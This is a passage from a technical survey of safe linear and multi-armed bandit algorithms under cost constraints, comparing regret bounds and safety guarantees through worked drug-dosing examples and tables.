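Pacchiano and colleagues use this idea in their algorithm Linear Constraint Linear UCB (LC-LUCB), where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It works like OPLB, their linear algorithm for the policy constraint, but chooses a single action in each round instead of a mixed policy. The learner forms a pessimistic safe set of all available actions whose estimated cost plus a confidence width is at most τ. It then plays the action in this set with the highest optimistic reward, which again includes the factor α.

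If the safe action is the zero vector, an action x belongs to the pessimistic safe set when

⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) ≤ τ

Here μ̂ is the estimate of μ, and β and Σ have the same meaning as in OPLB. Halving x halves both terms on the left, so a short enough x in any direction passes the test even before the learner has any data. The safe action always passes, so the learner always has at least one action available.

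With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence widths are large enough in every round to keep the mean cost of every action the learner plays at or below τ. OPLB's guarantee, by contrast, still allows the learner to draw an unsafe action. Because this guarantee limits only the mean cost, the cost that an individual patient incurs may still exceed τ.

The guarantee also depends on the cost being linear. Suppose the mean cost of a dose d is d². A learner that assumes cost is proportional to dose has tried only doses of 0.1, which cost 0.01 on average, so it estimates the cost of a full dose as 0.1. Even if it adds 0.1 for possible error, it will accept a dose of 0.5, which has a true mean cost of 0.25. Sridharan and Yoo allow for some curvature, but the learner must know the shape of the curve in advance.

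The regret of LC-LUCB is at most of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T

up to logarithmic factors. The proof is nearly the same as for the policy constraint, with the same α. There, Pacchiano and colleagues mixed the best policy with the safe action until it passed the cost test. Here they move the best action along the line towards x₀, and star-convexity ensures that the resulting point is an action the learner could play.

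As with OPB, the constants in the bound are large. In a two-dimensional problem with vectors no longer than 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1, δ = 0.05, τ = 0.1, and a safe action with zero reward and cost, the bound is larger than T, and so gives no information, until T reaches about 1.1 million rounds.

As with OPLB, finding the action with the highest optimistic reward can be difficult, even for a convex action set. It is easy if the set consists of finitely many lines from the safe action, as with drugs A and B. For each line, the learner finds the point farthest from the safe action that passes the cost test. It then compares the optimistic rewards of these points and the safe action.

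### Two earlier algorithms

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* introduced an algorithm called Safe-LUCB in 2019. In this problem, the learner observes losses (negative rewards) but never costs. The same unknown vector determines both, so the learner can learn about costs from the losses.

Safe-LUCB first explores by playing only random actions from a small set known to be safe. The set consists of sufficiently short actions, whose safety follows from a user-supplied upper bound on the length of the unknown vector. The algorithm then builds a pessimistic safe set and plays optimistically within it. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) if the best safe action has a cost exactly at the safety limit.

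The exponent follows from a rough calculation. After n rounds of exploration, the estimates are off by about 1/√n, so the pessimistic safe set stops short of the best action by about that much. Exploration loses up to about n in reward, and the remaining rounds lose about T/√n. These losses are equal when n = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, that is 10,000 rounds of exploration, with a loss of up to about 10,000 during exploration and about the same afterwards. If the best action's cost is below the limit by a known amount, a much shorter exploration phase brings that action into the safe set, and regret grows only as √T.

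In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) require each action's expected reward to stay above a threshold with high probability. Their algorithm combines arms known to be safe with exploratory ones, and its expected regret is at most of order √T log T.

*Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* modeled costs with their own unknown vector and let the learner observe noisy costs, as in LC-LUCB. Its algorithm, Safe-LTS, is based on Thompson sampling, in which the learner adds random noise to its reward estimate and acts as if the result were correct. This added noise makes the learner try actions whose rewards it currently underestimates.

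Safe-LTS chooses actions at random, but it can still satisfy the action constraint because it fixes the pessimistic safe set before adding the noise. Whatever the noise is, the action it chooses is in that set.

The cost limit again keeps the learner away from good actions early on, and Safe-LTS compensates with more noise. If all vectors have length at most 1 and τ is 0.1, the required noise is larger by a factor of 1 + 2/0.1 = 21. Safe-LTS's known safe action is the zero vector, and this factor equals LC-LUCB's α for a safe action with zero reward and cost. Safe-LTS has regret of order d^(3/2)√T, which is worse than LC-LUCB's by a factor of √d.

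Pacchiano and colleagues compared the two algorithms in two simulations. In the first, the actions lay on ten lines from the zero vector in ten dimensions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. In the second, the actions formed a ball in five or ten dimensions, with randomly drawn problems. LC-LUCB had lower regret in both. The cost plots are averages over ten runs, so they don't show whether every action was safe. At the threshold of 0.8 in the first simulation, the limit doesn't bind, because some of the actions with the highest reward cost less than 0.561.

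### Choosing a direction first

LC-LUCB needs a large α because it compares actions only within the pessimistic set. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this need by choosing an action's direction separately from its distance from zero. Their algorithm, ROFUL, also keeps an optimistic set of all actions that might be safe. It picks the most promising action in that set, then scales it back towards the zero action until it is in the pessimistic set.

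Suppose τ is 0.1 and a full dose of drug A has an estimated cost of 0.3 and an estimated reward of 0.8, each with a confidence width of 0.1. At best, a full dose costs 0.2, so half a dose might be safe and might earn 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. At worst, a full dose costs 0.4, so the largest dose certain to be safe is a quarter. If the learner already knows that drug B earns 0.4 at its largest safe dose, ROFUL chooses drug A because it might earn 0.45, but gives only a quarter of a dose.

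A learner restricted to the pessimistic set would value that quarter dose at 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and choose drug B. LC-LUCB corrects this with α = 21, which raises the quarter dose's optimistic reward to 0.25 × (0.8 + 2.1) = 0.725. ROFUL also tries drug A, but without inflating the reward as much.

ROFUL's regret bound is also of order d√T. Hutchinson and colleagues prove tighter bounds in two special cases. For action sets made of finitely many lines, another of their algorithms reduces the order to √(dT). If the best direction beats all others by a fixed margin, the learner finds it in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log T. After that, it only has to learn how far it can safely go in that direction, so the part of the regret that grows as √T no longer depends on d.

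### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many of these methods are slow because the learner has to solve a hard optimization problem in every round. Gangrade and Saligrama's S-COLTS algorithm (2025) reduces this computation by adding noise to the cost estimates as well as the reward estimates. The learner finds the best action under the noisy estimates, then scales it back towards the known safe action until the resulting action is certain to be safe. If the action set is a polytope (a region with flat sides), the optimization problem is a linear program.

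The learner adds a random vector to the reward estimate and subtracts the same vector from each cost estimate. Noise that raises an action's estimated reward therefore also lowers its estimated costs. With separate noise for each of m constraints, the best action would need a favorable draw on all of them at once, and existing proofs for that approach give regret bounds that grow exponentially with m.

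With high probability, S-COLTS never plays an unsafe action, and its regret is at most of order

(1 + Δ/Γ) × √(d³T)

where Γ is the safety gap and Δ is the difference in reward between the best safe action and the known one. Since Δ is at most 1 − r₀, this ratio is never larger than the one in LC-LUCB's bound. But the power of d is higher, as in Safe-LTS.

The table leaves out the safety gap and logarithmic factors.

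| Algorithm | Action set | Regret grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB | convex | T^(2/3), or √T if the best action is below the limit by a known amount |
| Safe-LTS | convex | d^(3/2)√T |
| ROFUL | star-convex | d√T |
| LC-LUCB | star-convex, may change between rounds | d√T |
| S-COLTS | convex | d^(3/2)√T |

Star-convexity isn't strictly necessary, either. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car at an intersection. The car can go slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate and merge first, but anything in between risks a collision, so no line of available actions joins the slow option to the fast one.

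Roknilamouki and colleagues' learner first tries small variations around its safe action in every direction, which are safe because a short step changes a linear cost only slightly. From the results it estimates the cost vector, and so the cost of the fast option, without having to try the speeds in between. The method requires some room to back off from actions close to the limit. Otherwise, the pessimistic test might keep rejecting a best action that costs exactly τ, and the learner would have no slightly lower-cost version to play instead.

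### How much regret is unavoidable?

For LC-LUCB's setting, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that any algorithm has, on some problem and for any sufficiently large T, a regret of at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀) / (21(τ − c₀)²)

The first expression comes from an unconstrained problem whose actions fill a cube. It doesn't contradict the √(dT) bound of Hutchinson and colleagues, which applies only to action sets made up of finitely many lines. The second expression is the same as under the policy constraint.

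The lower and upper bounds on regret are far apart when the safety gap is small. If d is fixed and the gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/8), the lower bound grows as T^(3/4) and LC-LUCB's upper bound grows as T^(7/8). Without a constraint, regret would grow as √T.

Regret can grow more slowly than √T with a different kind of feedback. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) studies learners that get rewards and costs from a quantum circuit they can also run in reverse, which lets them estimate averages from far fewer queries. The algorithm builds on S-COLTS and plays only safe actions with high probability, and its regret grows as a power of log T.

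Even then, safety has a price. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret is at least of order

Δ × min(T, 1/Γ)

even if the learner knows the safety gap exactly. Halving the gap doubles this bound, whereas it quadruples the second expression in the classical one. The faster rate requires a system that a quantum computer can simulate. A clinical trial yields one noisy observation per patient, so the √T barrier still applies there.

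### Equal regret, unequal reward

OPLB and LC-LUCB have regret bounds of the same order, but OPLB's regret is relative to the best mixed policy, while LC-LUCB's is relative to the best safe action. These benchmarks have the same expected reward when the action set is convex, but the mixed policy's can be higher when the set is only star-convex.

In the earlier example of drugs that a doctor can't combine, let τ be 0.1. A full dose of A has a mean reward of 0.5 and a mean cost of 0.05, and a full dose of B has a mean reward of 1 and a mean cost of 0.5. Smaller doses have proportionally smaller rewards and costs. The largest safe dose of B is 0.2 of a full dose, which earns 0.2, so the best safe action is a full dose of A, which earns 0.5. The best mixed policy gives a full dose of B one time in nine and a full dose of A otherwise. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 and its expected reward is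 about 0.556.

Suppose each learner has a regret of 300 over 10,000 rounds. The learner under the policy constraint then earns a total reward of about 5,256, and the learner under the action constraint earns 4,700. The first learner's benchmark also includes about 1,111 doses with a mean cost five times the permitted level.

The comparison also depends on what a paper calls an action. To prove their lower bound for LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues treat a mixed policy's list of probabilities as a single action, whose mean cost is the policy's expected cost. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in an example about reading out a quantum bit. The learner has several readout circuits, each with some chance of knocking the bit into the wrong energy level, and an action is a set of probabilities for using them. Keeping every such action safe is a policy constraint on the circuits, because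 it limits the average chance of an error but an individual circuit may exceed the limit. If the limit applied to each circuit separately, the problem would again have a finite list of arms, and the learner would have no safe way to try a circuit it knows nothing about.

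## What if a few unsafe actions are allowed during learning?

When arms are unrelated, a learner must play an untested arm to find out whether it is safe. Chen and colleagues accept this risk in their paper on multi-armed bandits and try to keep unsafe plays rare. Their algorithm guarantees nothing about any particular round and doesn't need a known safe action. Yet in the two-arm example it takes far fewer unsafe actions than the best mixed policy, which satisfies the policy constraint in every round.

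### Charging each round separately

Chen and colleagues measure performance with a penalty for each round. Let r* be the mean reward of the best safe arm. The penalty in round t is

max(r* − r(Aₜ), c(Aₜ) − τ)

which is the larger of the lost reward and the excess cost. The best safe arm has a penalty of 0. Any other safe arm earns less than r*, and any unsafe arm costs more than τ, so every other arm has a positive penalty. Since no round has a negative penalty, a good round can't make up for an unsafe one. A high reward doesn't reduce the penalty for an unsafe arm either.

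In the two-arm example, r* is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, so arm 2 has a penalty of max(0.5 − 1, 1 − 0.1) = 0.9. The best mixed policy plays arm 2 about 1,000 times in 10,000 rounds and accumulates a total penalty of about 900. Always playing arm 1 has a total penalty of 0, although its regret against the mixed benchmark is 500.

The penalty is small when the excess is small. For example, an arm with a mean cost of 0.11 and a high reward has a penalty of only 0.01. Chen and colleagues think this suits clinical trials, where slightly more nausea than desired may be worth accepting for a few patients to find a good drug. But the formula puts reward and cost on a single scale, so someone has to decide how much lost benefit is as bad as a given amount of extra harm.

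### Optimism about both reward and cost

OPB, the algorithm for the policy constraint, uses high estimates of cost, while Chen and colleagues' algorithm uses low ones. Their algorithm is therefore optimistic about both cost and reward, or "doubly optimistic".

1. The learner plays every arm once.
2. In each later round, it computes a lower bound on each arm's mean cost and an upper bound on its mean reward.
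3. It keeps every arm whose lower cost bound is at most τ, because such an arm could still be safe.
4. It plays the arm with the highest reward bound among those it kept.

If an unsafe arm looks attractive, the learner plays it, and each play brings its lower cost bound closer to its true mean cost. Once the bound passes τ, the learner drops the arm. The best safe arm almost always stays available, because its lower cost bound is rarely above its true mean cost. OPB needs the factor α because its high cost estimates can rule out the best policy, but this learner uses low cost estimates and does not need α.

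The bounds use a measure of how easily data can distinguish a probability p from a probability q:

d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

After n plays with an average cost of ĉ, an arm's lower cost bound in round t is the smallest q for which

n × d(ĉ‖q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t

Arm 2 always costs 1, and d(1‖0.1) = ln 10, so the learner keeps arm 2 available as long as n ln 10 is at most ln t + 3 ln ln t, where n is the number of times it has played arm 2. Arm 2 also has the highest possible reward bound, so the learner plays it whenever it is available (if ties go to arm 2). Because ln t + 3 ln ln t grows slowly with t, a dropped arm occasionally returns. The learner plays arm 2 in rounds 2, 4, 10, 28, 102, 443 and 2,196, and for the eighth time just after round 12,000.

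Over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays arm 2 seven times, for a total penalty of 6.3. In each of those seven rounds it plays arm 2 with probability 1, so its expected cost is ten times the threshold and it violates the policy constraint. The best mixed policy never violates that constraint but takes about 1,000 unsafe actions.

The learner pays for this in reward. Its expected total is about 5,004, compared with 5,500 for the mixed policy.

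### The logarithmic bound

For an unsafe arm with mean cost c, Chen and colleagues prove that the expected number of plays is at most

ln T / d(c‖τ)

plus terms that grow more slowly than ln T. For arm 2 this leading term is ln T / ln 10, which is 4 at T = 10,000. To see why, suppose that arm 2 had a mean cost of 0.1 and each cost were 0 or 1. Four costs of 1 in a row would then have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so after four plays the learner has strong evidence that the arm is unsafe.

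The smaller terms matter in a run of this length. With them, the bound for arm 2 is

(ln T + 3 ln ln T) / ln 10 + 2

or 4 + 2.9 + 2 = 8.9 plays. For a million rounds it is 11.4, while the best mixed policy would play arm 2 about 100,000 times.

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It applies to any algorithm that, on every problem, plays each arm other than the best one fewer times than any fixed power of T. In the long run, such an algorithm must play an unsafe arm with a high reward at least about ln T / d(c‖τ) times, so the leading term of the upper bound can't be improved for such arms. If an unsafe arm also earns less than r*, the learner can rule it out on either ground, and the upper bound uses whichever is easier to detect. For these arms, the upper and lower bounds may differ by a factor of two.

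Arm 2 is an easy case because its cost is far above the threshold. The next table shows the leading term for other unsafe arms at T = 10,000, assuming they earn more than the best safe arm.

| Mean cost of the unsafe arm | Leading term for its plays | Penalty per play | Leading term for the total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 207 | 0.1 | 21 |
| 0.11 | 17,000 (more than T) | 0.01 | at most 100, if played in every round |

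A learner may play an arm with a mean cost of 0.11 in almost every round, because 10,000 observations aren't enough to show that the arm is unsafe. The number of unsafe plays can thus be very large even when the total penalty is modest. For this reason, Chen and colleagues penalize the excess cost instead of counting unsafe plays.

They illustrate the problem with data from a real trial of an arthritis drug, which recorded benefits and infection rates at five doses. With τ = 0.21, the best safe dose is 75 mg, and the 25 mg and 300 mg doses are unsafe. The leading term in the number of unsafe plays is 81 ln T, or about 880 in 50,000 rounds. With τ = 0.2, the 150 mg dose would also be unsafe, by just 0.009. Chen and colleagues estimate that the learner would then need 100,000 patients, far more than any trial of this kind enrolls, before it gave that dose less than about a third of the time.

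In the same simulations, versions of the algorithm that draw random reward estimates, as in Thompson sampling, did better than the version with fixed bounds. Random cost estimates don't work as well, because if the best safe arm costs exactly τ, its estimate will be above τ in a constant share of rounds, however much data the learner has, and the learner will keep rejecting the arm. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a low quantile of the cost estimate's distribution.

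### The comparison with policy-based algorithms

Chen and colleagues compared their doubly optimistic algorithm with two that choose mixed policies, the one by Pacchiano and colleagues and an older one for limits on total cost. All three used the same type of confidence bound. In the simulation described earlier where the best policy is a single safe arm, the doubly optimistic algorithm's 550 or so unsafe plays were about 1% of rounds, compared with at least 16% for the other two. That count is close to the leading term in the theory, which is about 540 because the only unsafe arm has a mean cost of 0.6, the threshold is 0.5, and d(0.6‖0.5) is about 0.02.

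Optimism about costs doesn't explain the difference, because the older algorithm also uses low estimates of cost and took even more unsafe actions than the one by Pacchiano and colleagues. This result fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that a search over mixtures needs more exploration. Neither policy-based algorithm was designed to limit unsafe plays, so the simulation shows that they are unsuitable for this goal but doesn't show that they fail at their own.

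### Linear bandits

With a finite list of arms, a learner can identify the best safe arm without knowing its cost exactly. The problem is harder when a dose can take any value, because the best safe dose often has a mean cost of exactly τ, and the learner has to find the dose where that happens.

Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024), in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, study this problem using two totals. The first is the reward lost in rounds where the action earns less than the best safe action. The second is the excess cost in rounds where the action is unsafe. They prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which at least one of these totals is at least of order √T in expectation.

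The proof uses a single drug. Its mean reward equals the dose, its mean cost is a times the dose, and the threshold is 0.25. For T = 10,000, suppose a is either 0.505 or 0.495, so the largest safe dose is about 0.495 or 0.505, respectively. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 doses near 0.5 give an estimate of a with a standard error of 0.02, twice the difference between the two values, so the learner can't reliably tell them apart. If it mostly gives doses above 0.5, it exceeds the threshold when a is 0.505. If it mostly gives lower doses, it loses reward when a is 0.495. The smallest difference a learner can detect is proportional to 1/√T, and a loss of that size in each of T rounds gives a total proportional to √T.

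An algorithm that keeps every action safe has no excess cost, so on such problems its lost reward must grow at least as fast as √T. Gangrade and colleagues propose an algorithm called DOSS (Doubly-Optimistic Safe Selection) that accepts some excess cost in order to lose less reward. It considers every action that would be safe under at least one plausible cost vector and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. Under a mild condition on the constraints, its lost reward grows as log² T, and its excess cost grows as d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

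The best safe action is a corner of the safe region, where d of the constraints hold with equality. DOSS soon learns which constraints meet at that corner, but it can only estimate the corner's position. Because it is optimistic, in most rounds it picks an action that earns at least as much as the best safe action but has a cost slightly above the limit. Under the action constraint, nearly all of these actions would be violations, whereas the doubly optimistic learner in the two-arm example had only seven violations.

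### Ignoring tiny violations

The excess cost looks much better if violations of at most ε don't count. Let ρₜ be the confidence width for the action in round t, which limits its excess cost. Gangrade and colleagues use the fact that the sum of ρₜ² over all rounds is at most of order d² log² T. A violation larger than ε can occur only when ρₜ > ε, and then ρₜ is less than ρₜ²/ε. The total of these larger violations is therefore at most of order

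d² log² T / ε

This holds for every ε at once, so the learner doesn't need to know which ε the user cares about. But the constants are large. With d = 2, one unknown constraint, noise with a standard deviation of 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the bound at 10,000 rounds is about 29,000, more than the total could ever be.

The growth rate depends on how the penalty treats small violations. If each excess is squared, the total grows as log² T. If it is raised to a power h below 2, the total grows as T^(1−h/2), up to logarithmic factors. As h approaches 0, every violation counts almost equally and the rate approaches T, which is consistent with most of DOSS's actions being slightly unsafe.

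Gangrade and colleagues compared DOSS with Safe-LTS, which keeps every action safe, on a two-dimensional problem with an unknown limit of 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, DOSS lost almost no reward and had a total excess cost of about 800, or 0.08 per round. Violations larger than 0.05 almost stopped after about 5,000 rounds. Safe-LTS had no violations but lost more than 7,000 in reward, out of a possible 20,000. The paper's main text gives this loss as 3,000, which seems to be the total amount by which Safe-LTS stayed below the limit. Which method did better depends on what the units of cost and reward stand for.

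DOSS is slow when there are many unknown constraints. With U unknown constraints, even a simplified version must solve (2d)^(U+1) convex problems per round, which is 64 million when d = 10 and U = 5. The noisy linear programs of Gangrade and Saligrama are a faster alternative. *Constrained learning in the bandit setting* (Chen, 2024) extends doubly optimistic play to generalized linear models, which can represent the probability of a side effect.

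### When is a soft limit good enough?

In their work on linear bandits, Chen and colleagues defend soft limits as "a pragmatic view" of how people use thresholds. A drop in a patient's liver-function score that slightly exceeds the limit has practically the same effect on health as one just within it, and engineers build wide safety margins into their designs. Since the limit applies to a mean, even a permitted treatment harms some patients, and a treatment whose mean is slightly above the limit harms only a few more.

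Gangrade and colleagues add that a known safe action may be hard to find. Even what seems an obvious choice, giving no drugs, may leave no safety gap. If each dose of one drug requires a proportional dose of another to control its side effects, giving neither puts the patient exactly at the limit of this constraint. An algorithm that relies on a safety gap can't start there.

These arguments are convincing for small violations. But Chen and colleagues also write that "occasional large violations are fine for the long-run operation of a system". That may be true of a website that annoys a few customers, but not of a system where a single violation can kill a patient or destroy the system itself, because later good rounds can't undo the harm.

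*Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner with a budget that rises by 1 after a success and falls by 1 after a failure. Ordinary regret doesn't fully capture the danger of running out of budget, so the paper adds the expected loss from ruin. In the two-arm example, if a single cost of 1 ends the run, the doubly optimistic learner is certain to fail in round 2, when it first tries arm 2. A logarithmic bound on unsafe plays doesn't help here, because the first one ends the run. The best mixed policy lasts ten rounds on average.

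Even when the run can continue, the rare later plays of an unsafe action may be hard to justify. The patient in round 2,196 receives a treatment that harmed all six earlier patients who got it. The algorithm gives it again because it requires more evidence to rule out a treatment as the number of rounds grows, but a doctor would probably have stopped using it long before.

Chen and colleagues ask whether a learner could begin optimistically, gather information quickly and then switch to pessimistic cost estimates. That might prevent the late unsafe plays, but the learner would still have to risk trying each arm for the first time.

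## Does a safe average cost make the outcome safe?

An algorithm that keeps every action safe, such as LC-LUCB, limits only each action's mean cost, so noise can still push a patient's cost above the threshold.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and there are two treatments. The first always costs exactly 0.09. The second has a normally distributed cost with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both satisfy the action constraint, but the second costs more than 0.1 for 31% of patients, even though its mean is lower.

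Chen and colleagues call limits on a mean "pseudo-constraints", by analogy with "pseudo-regret", which is regret computed from mean rewards instead of the rewards received. A learner with low pseudo-regret can still receive low rewards by chance. The published version of that work, by Gangrade and colleagues, drops the term but still limits the mean.

A limit on the mean cost barely restricts how often the cost exceeds that limit. Suppose τ = 0.1 and a treatment has a cost of 0.101 for 99% of patients and 0 for the rest. Its mean cost is just under τ, but its cost exceeds τ for 99% of patients. Markov's inequality gives a useful bound only on the probability of much larger costs.

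When the cost is 1 for an adverse event and 0 otherwise, the mean cost is the probability of an adverse event, so for any τ below 1 the outcome constraint is the same as an action constraint with threshold δ. The two constraints differ when the cost measures the degree of harm, such as a rise in a toxicity score.

### A margin for noise

Dragazis and Pacchiano study harm of this kind. Let x describe the patient, and let z be the effective dose, which rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at a full dose. The learner knows in advance how the amount of drug determines z. The patient's cost is

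C = z × (c(x) + ξ)

where c(x) is the mean cost of a full dose for this patient and ξ is noise with mean zero. Halving z halves both the mean cost and the noise. The reward has the same form, with its own mean and noise.

The noise must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that for some number κ and every λ, the average of exp(λξ) is at most exp(λ²κ²/2). For normally distributed noise, κ can be the standard deviation. Applying Markov's inequality to exp(λξ), as in the proof of the Hoeffding-Azuma inequality, gives

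P(ξ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−s²/(2κ²))

The right-hand side equals δ when s = κ√(2 ln(1/δ)). A dose therefore meets the outcome constraint if

z × (c(x) + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

The doctor adds a margin to the mean cost of a full dose, then scales the dose down until the total is at most τ.

With κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.30 before scaling by the dose. If a full dose has a mean cost of 0.2 for a patient and the limit τ is 0.1, the action constraint allows doses up to z = 0.5. At that dose the mean cost is exactly 0.1, so with normal noise the cost exceeds the limit half the time. The outcome condition allows doses only up to z = 0.1/0.50, or about 0.20, where the mean cost is 0.04 and the scaled margin is 0.06.

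The margin also limits the dose for patients whom the drug doesn't harm on average. If c(x) is 0, the largest permitted z is about 0.33, whereas the action constraint allows a full dose.

If the noise were the same at every dose, the condition would require the mean cost plus the margin to be at most τ. This is an action constraint with a lower threshold, which an algorithm such as LC-LUCB could enforce without any other change. But with the numbers above, the new threshold would be −0.20, and even giving no drug would violate it.

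When noise grows with the dose, lowering the threshold on mean cost to a single value for all patients does not give the right doses. The condition permits a mean cost of 0.04 for the patient with c(x) = 0.2 but only 0.014 for one with c(x) = 0.05. The second patient can have a larger dose, which adds more noise and leaves less of the limit for the mean cost.

The 1 − δ guarantee has to hold given the past, the current patient and the chosen dose. Dragazis and Pacchiano condition it on a history that already includes the current round's cost, which would make the probability either 0 or 1. Their formal noise assumption conditions only on earlier rounds, which is too little because the failure rate for some patients, such as those with weak kidneys, can be higher than the average over all patients. Gangrade and colleagues condition their noise assumption on both the past and the chosen action.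 The dosing model needs to condition on these and on the patient's description.

### Finding the safe dose

The learner doesn't know c(x). In the linear version of the model, c(x) is the inner product of the patient's d measurements with an unknown vector μ, and the mean reward of a full dose is their inner product with another unknown vector θ. The algorithm is called High Probability Constrained UCB.

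1. In the first round, the learner uses the highest mean cost that a full dose could have, which it computes from user-supplied limits on the lengths of x and μ. If that is 1, the first effective dose is 0.1/1.30, or about 0.08.
2. After each round with a positive dose, it divides the observed reward and cost by z. This gives noisy measurements of the reward and cost of a full dose.
3. It fits θ and μ to these measurements by least squares, then computes a high estimate of the next patient's reward and a high estimate of c(x).
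4. It adds the noise margin to the cost estimate and finds the largest dose that fits under τ.
5. It gives that dose if the high reward estimate is positive, and no drug otherwise.

For the patient in the example, a high estimate of 0.3 for c(x) gives an effective dose of 0.17. As the estimate falls towards the true value of 0.2, the dose rises towards 0.20.

Dragazis and Pacchiano point out that the user doesn't have to supply a known safe action. The model already contains one, because a zero dose always costs 0 and τ is positive. The safety gap is therefore τ. The assumption that a zero dose costs 0 would not suit a treatment where giving no drug is risky.

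The model also optimistically assumes that a hundredth of a dose is as informative as a full one. This would not hold for a blood test with a fixed measurement error, and a cautious learner would then learn slowly.

### Unlucky patients and mistaken estimates

The user chooses δ and δ′ separately. δ covers noise in the current patient's cost, and δ′ covers mistaken estimates of μ. Suppose δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.05. In at least 95% of runs, every dose satisfies the margin condition for the true μ, but the cost in each round can still exceed τ with a probability of up to 1%. In the remaining runs, the theory doesn't limit how often the cost exceeds τ, and one bad estimate can affect many patients in a row.

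More data shrink the estimation error, so the dose approaches the largest one the margin condition permits. The margin itself stays the same, and even a learner that knew μ exactly would need it, because past data don't predict the next patient's noise.

### Why the regret doesn't depend on δ

With high probability, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

(1 + M/τ) × d√T

up to logarithmic factors, where M is the largest mean that the user's limits allow for a full dose. When M is 1, the factor in front is the same as LC-LUCB's for a safe action with zero reward and cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano call the bound tight because d√T is the best possible rate for linear bandits in general. They don't prove a lower bound for their own dosing model. For nonlinear rewards and costs, they give a similar bound in which the eluder dimension, a measure of how hard a class of functions is to learn,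 replaces d.

δ doesn't appear because regret counts only what the learner loses by not knowing θ and μ. A smaller δ means smaller doses, but the benchmark, which knows θ and μ, has to leave the same margin.

A larger margin can reduce regret. Suppose the learner's high estimate of c(x) is 0.3 when the true value is 0.2. With a margin of 0.30, the benchmark's effective dose is 0.199 and the learner's is 0.166, a difference of 0.033. With a margin of 0.53, the doses are 0.138 and 0.121, and the difference falls to 0.017. The larger margin also doesn't make the learner's data worse, because small doses are as informative as large ones.

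The reward still falls. If every patient has c(x) = 0.2 and a full dose has a mean reward of 1, the best policy under the action constraint earns 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. With a margin of 0.30, the benchmark earns about 1,990, and with a margin of 0.53, it earns about 1,380. A comparison of regret bounds would not show this loss, which is the main drawback of the outcome constraint.

### One patient or the whole trial?

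A δ of 0.01 allows each patient up to a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, so the expected number who exceed it over 10,000 rounds is up to 100. If the chance were 1% in every round, the probability that no patient exceeded it would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

In practice the margin is more conservative than this, because the sub-Gaussian bound must hold for many noise distributions. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, a margin of 0.30 is three standard deviations and the true failure rate is about 0.12%, which is still about 12 patients in 10,000.

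To limit the chance of any excess in the whole run to 1%, the user can divide 0.01 by the number of rounds. Each round then has δ = 0.000001, and the failure probabilities add up to at most 0.01. The margin becomes

0.1 × √(2 ln 1,000,000) ≈ 0.53

The dose for the patient with c(x) = 0.2 drops from 0.20 to 0.14. A run of a million rounds would need a margin of 0.61 and a dose of 0.12. Because the margin grows only with the square root of a logarithm, protecting the whole run costs much less than one might fear. (The chance of mistaken estimates, δ′, comes on top of this 1%.)

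Dragazis and Pacchiano set out to "control realized cost at every round with high probability", which could mean a guarantee for each round separately or for all rounds together. Their lemma covers each round separately. In the abstract of a 2025 workshop version, they refer to applications that need "near-certainty", and for those the choice of δ should take into account the length of the run.

### When is certainty possible?

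Guaranteeing that every cost stays within the threshold requires a limit on the noise. If ξ never exceeds B, any dose with z × (c(x) + B) ≤ τ meets the threshold every time. The learner still has to estimate c(x), so a small chance of error remains unless it uses a worst-case value for c(x) too.

For noise between −B and B, a margin of B is usually better than the general sub-Gaussian margin. Such noise is sub-Gaussian with κ = B by Hoeffding's lemma, so the general margin is B√(2 ln(1/δ)), which is larger than B for every δ below about 0.61. For these δ, the general margin limits the user to a smaller dose and still allows failures. It is worth using only if κ is known to be well below B because large noise is rare.

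With normally distributed noise, every dose except zero has some chance of exceeding the threshold. That chance can be negligible, but a guarantee with a tiny δ depends on the shape of the noise distribution far out in its tail, where even a sample of 10,000 observations may have no data points.

The next table shows how much the assumption matters for the patient with c(x) = 0.2 and τ = 0.1. The third row uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality that needs only the standard deviation.

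| What the user knows about the noise | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Largest z | Margin at δ = 0.000001 | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| sub-Gaussian, κ = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| standard deviation 0.1, nothing else | 0.99 | 0.08 | 100 | 0.001 |
| never above 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Protecting a whole run requires only a small reduction in dose in the first two rows, under the assumption that very large noise is extremely rare. Without that assumption, the dose has to fall almost to zero.

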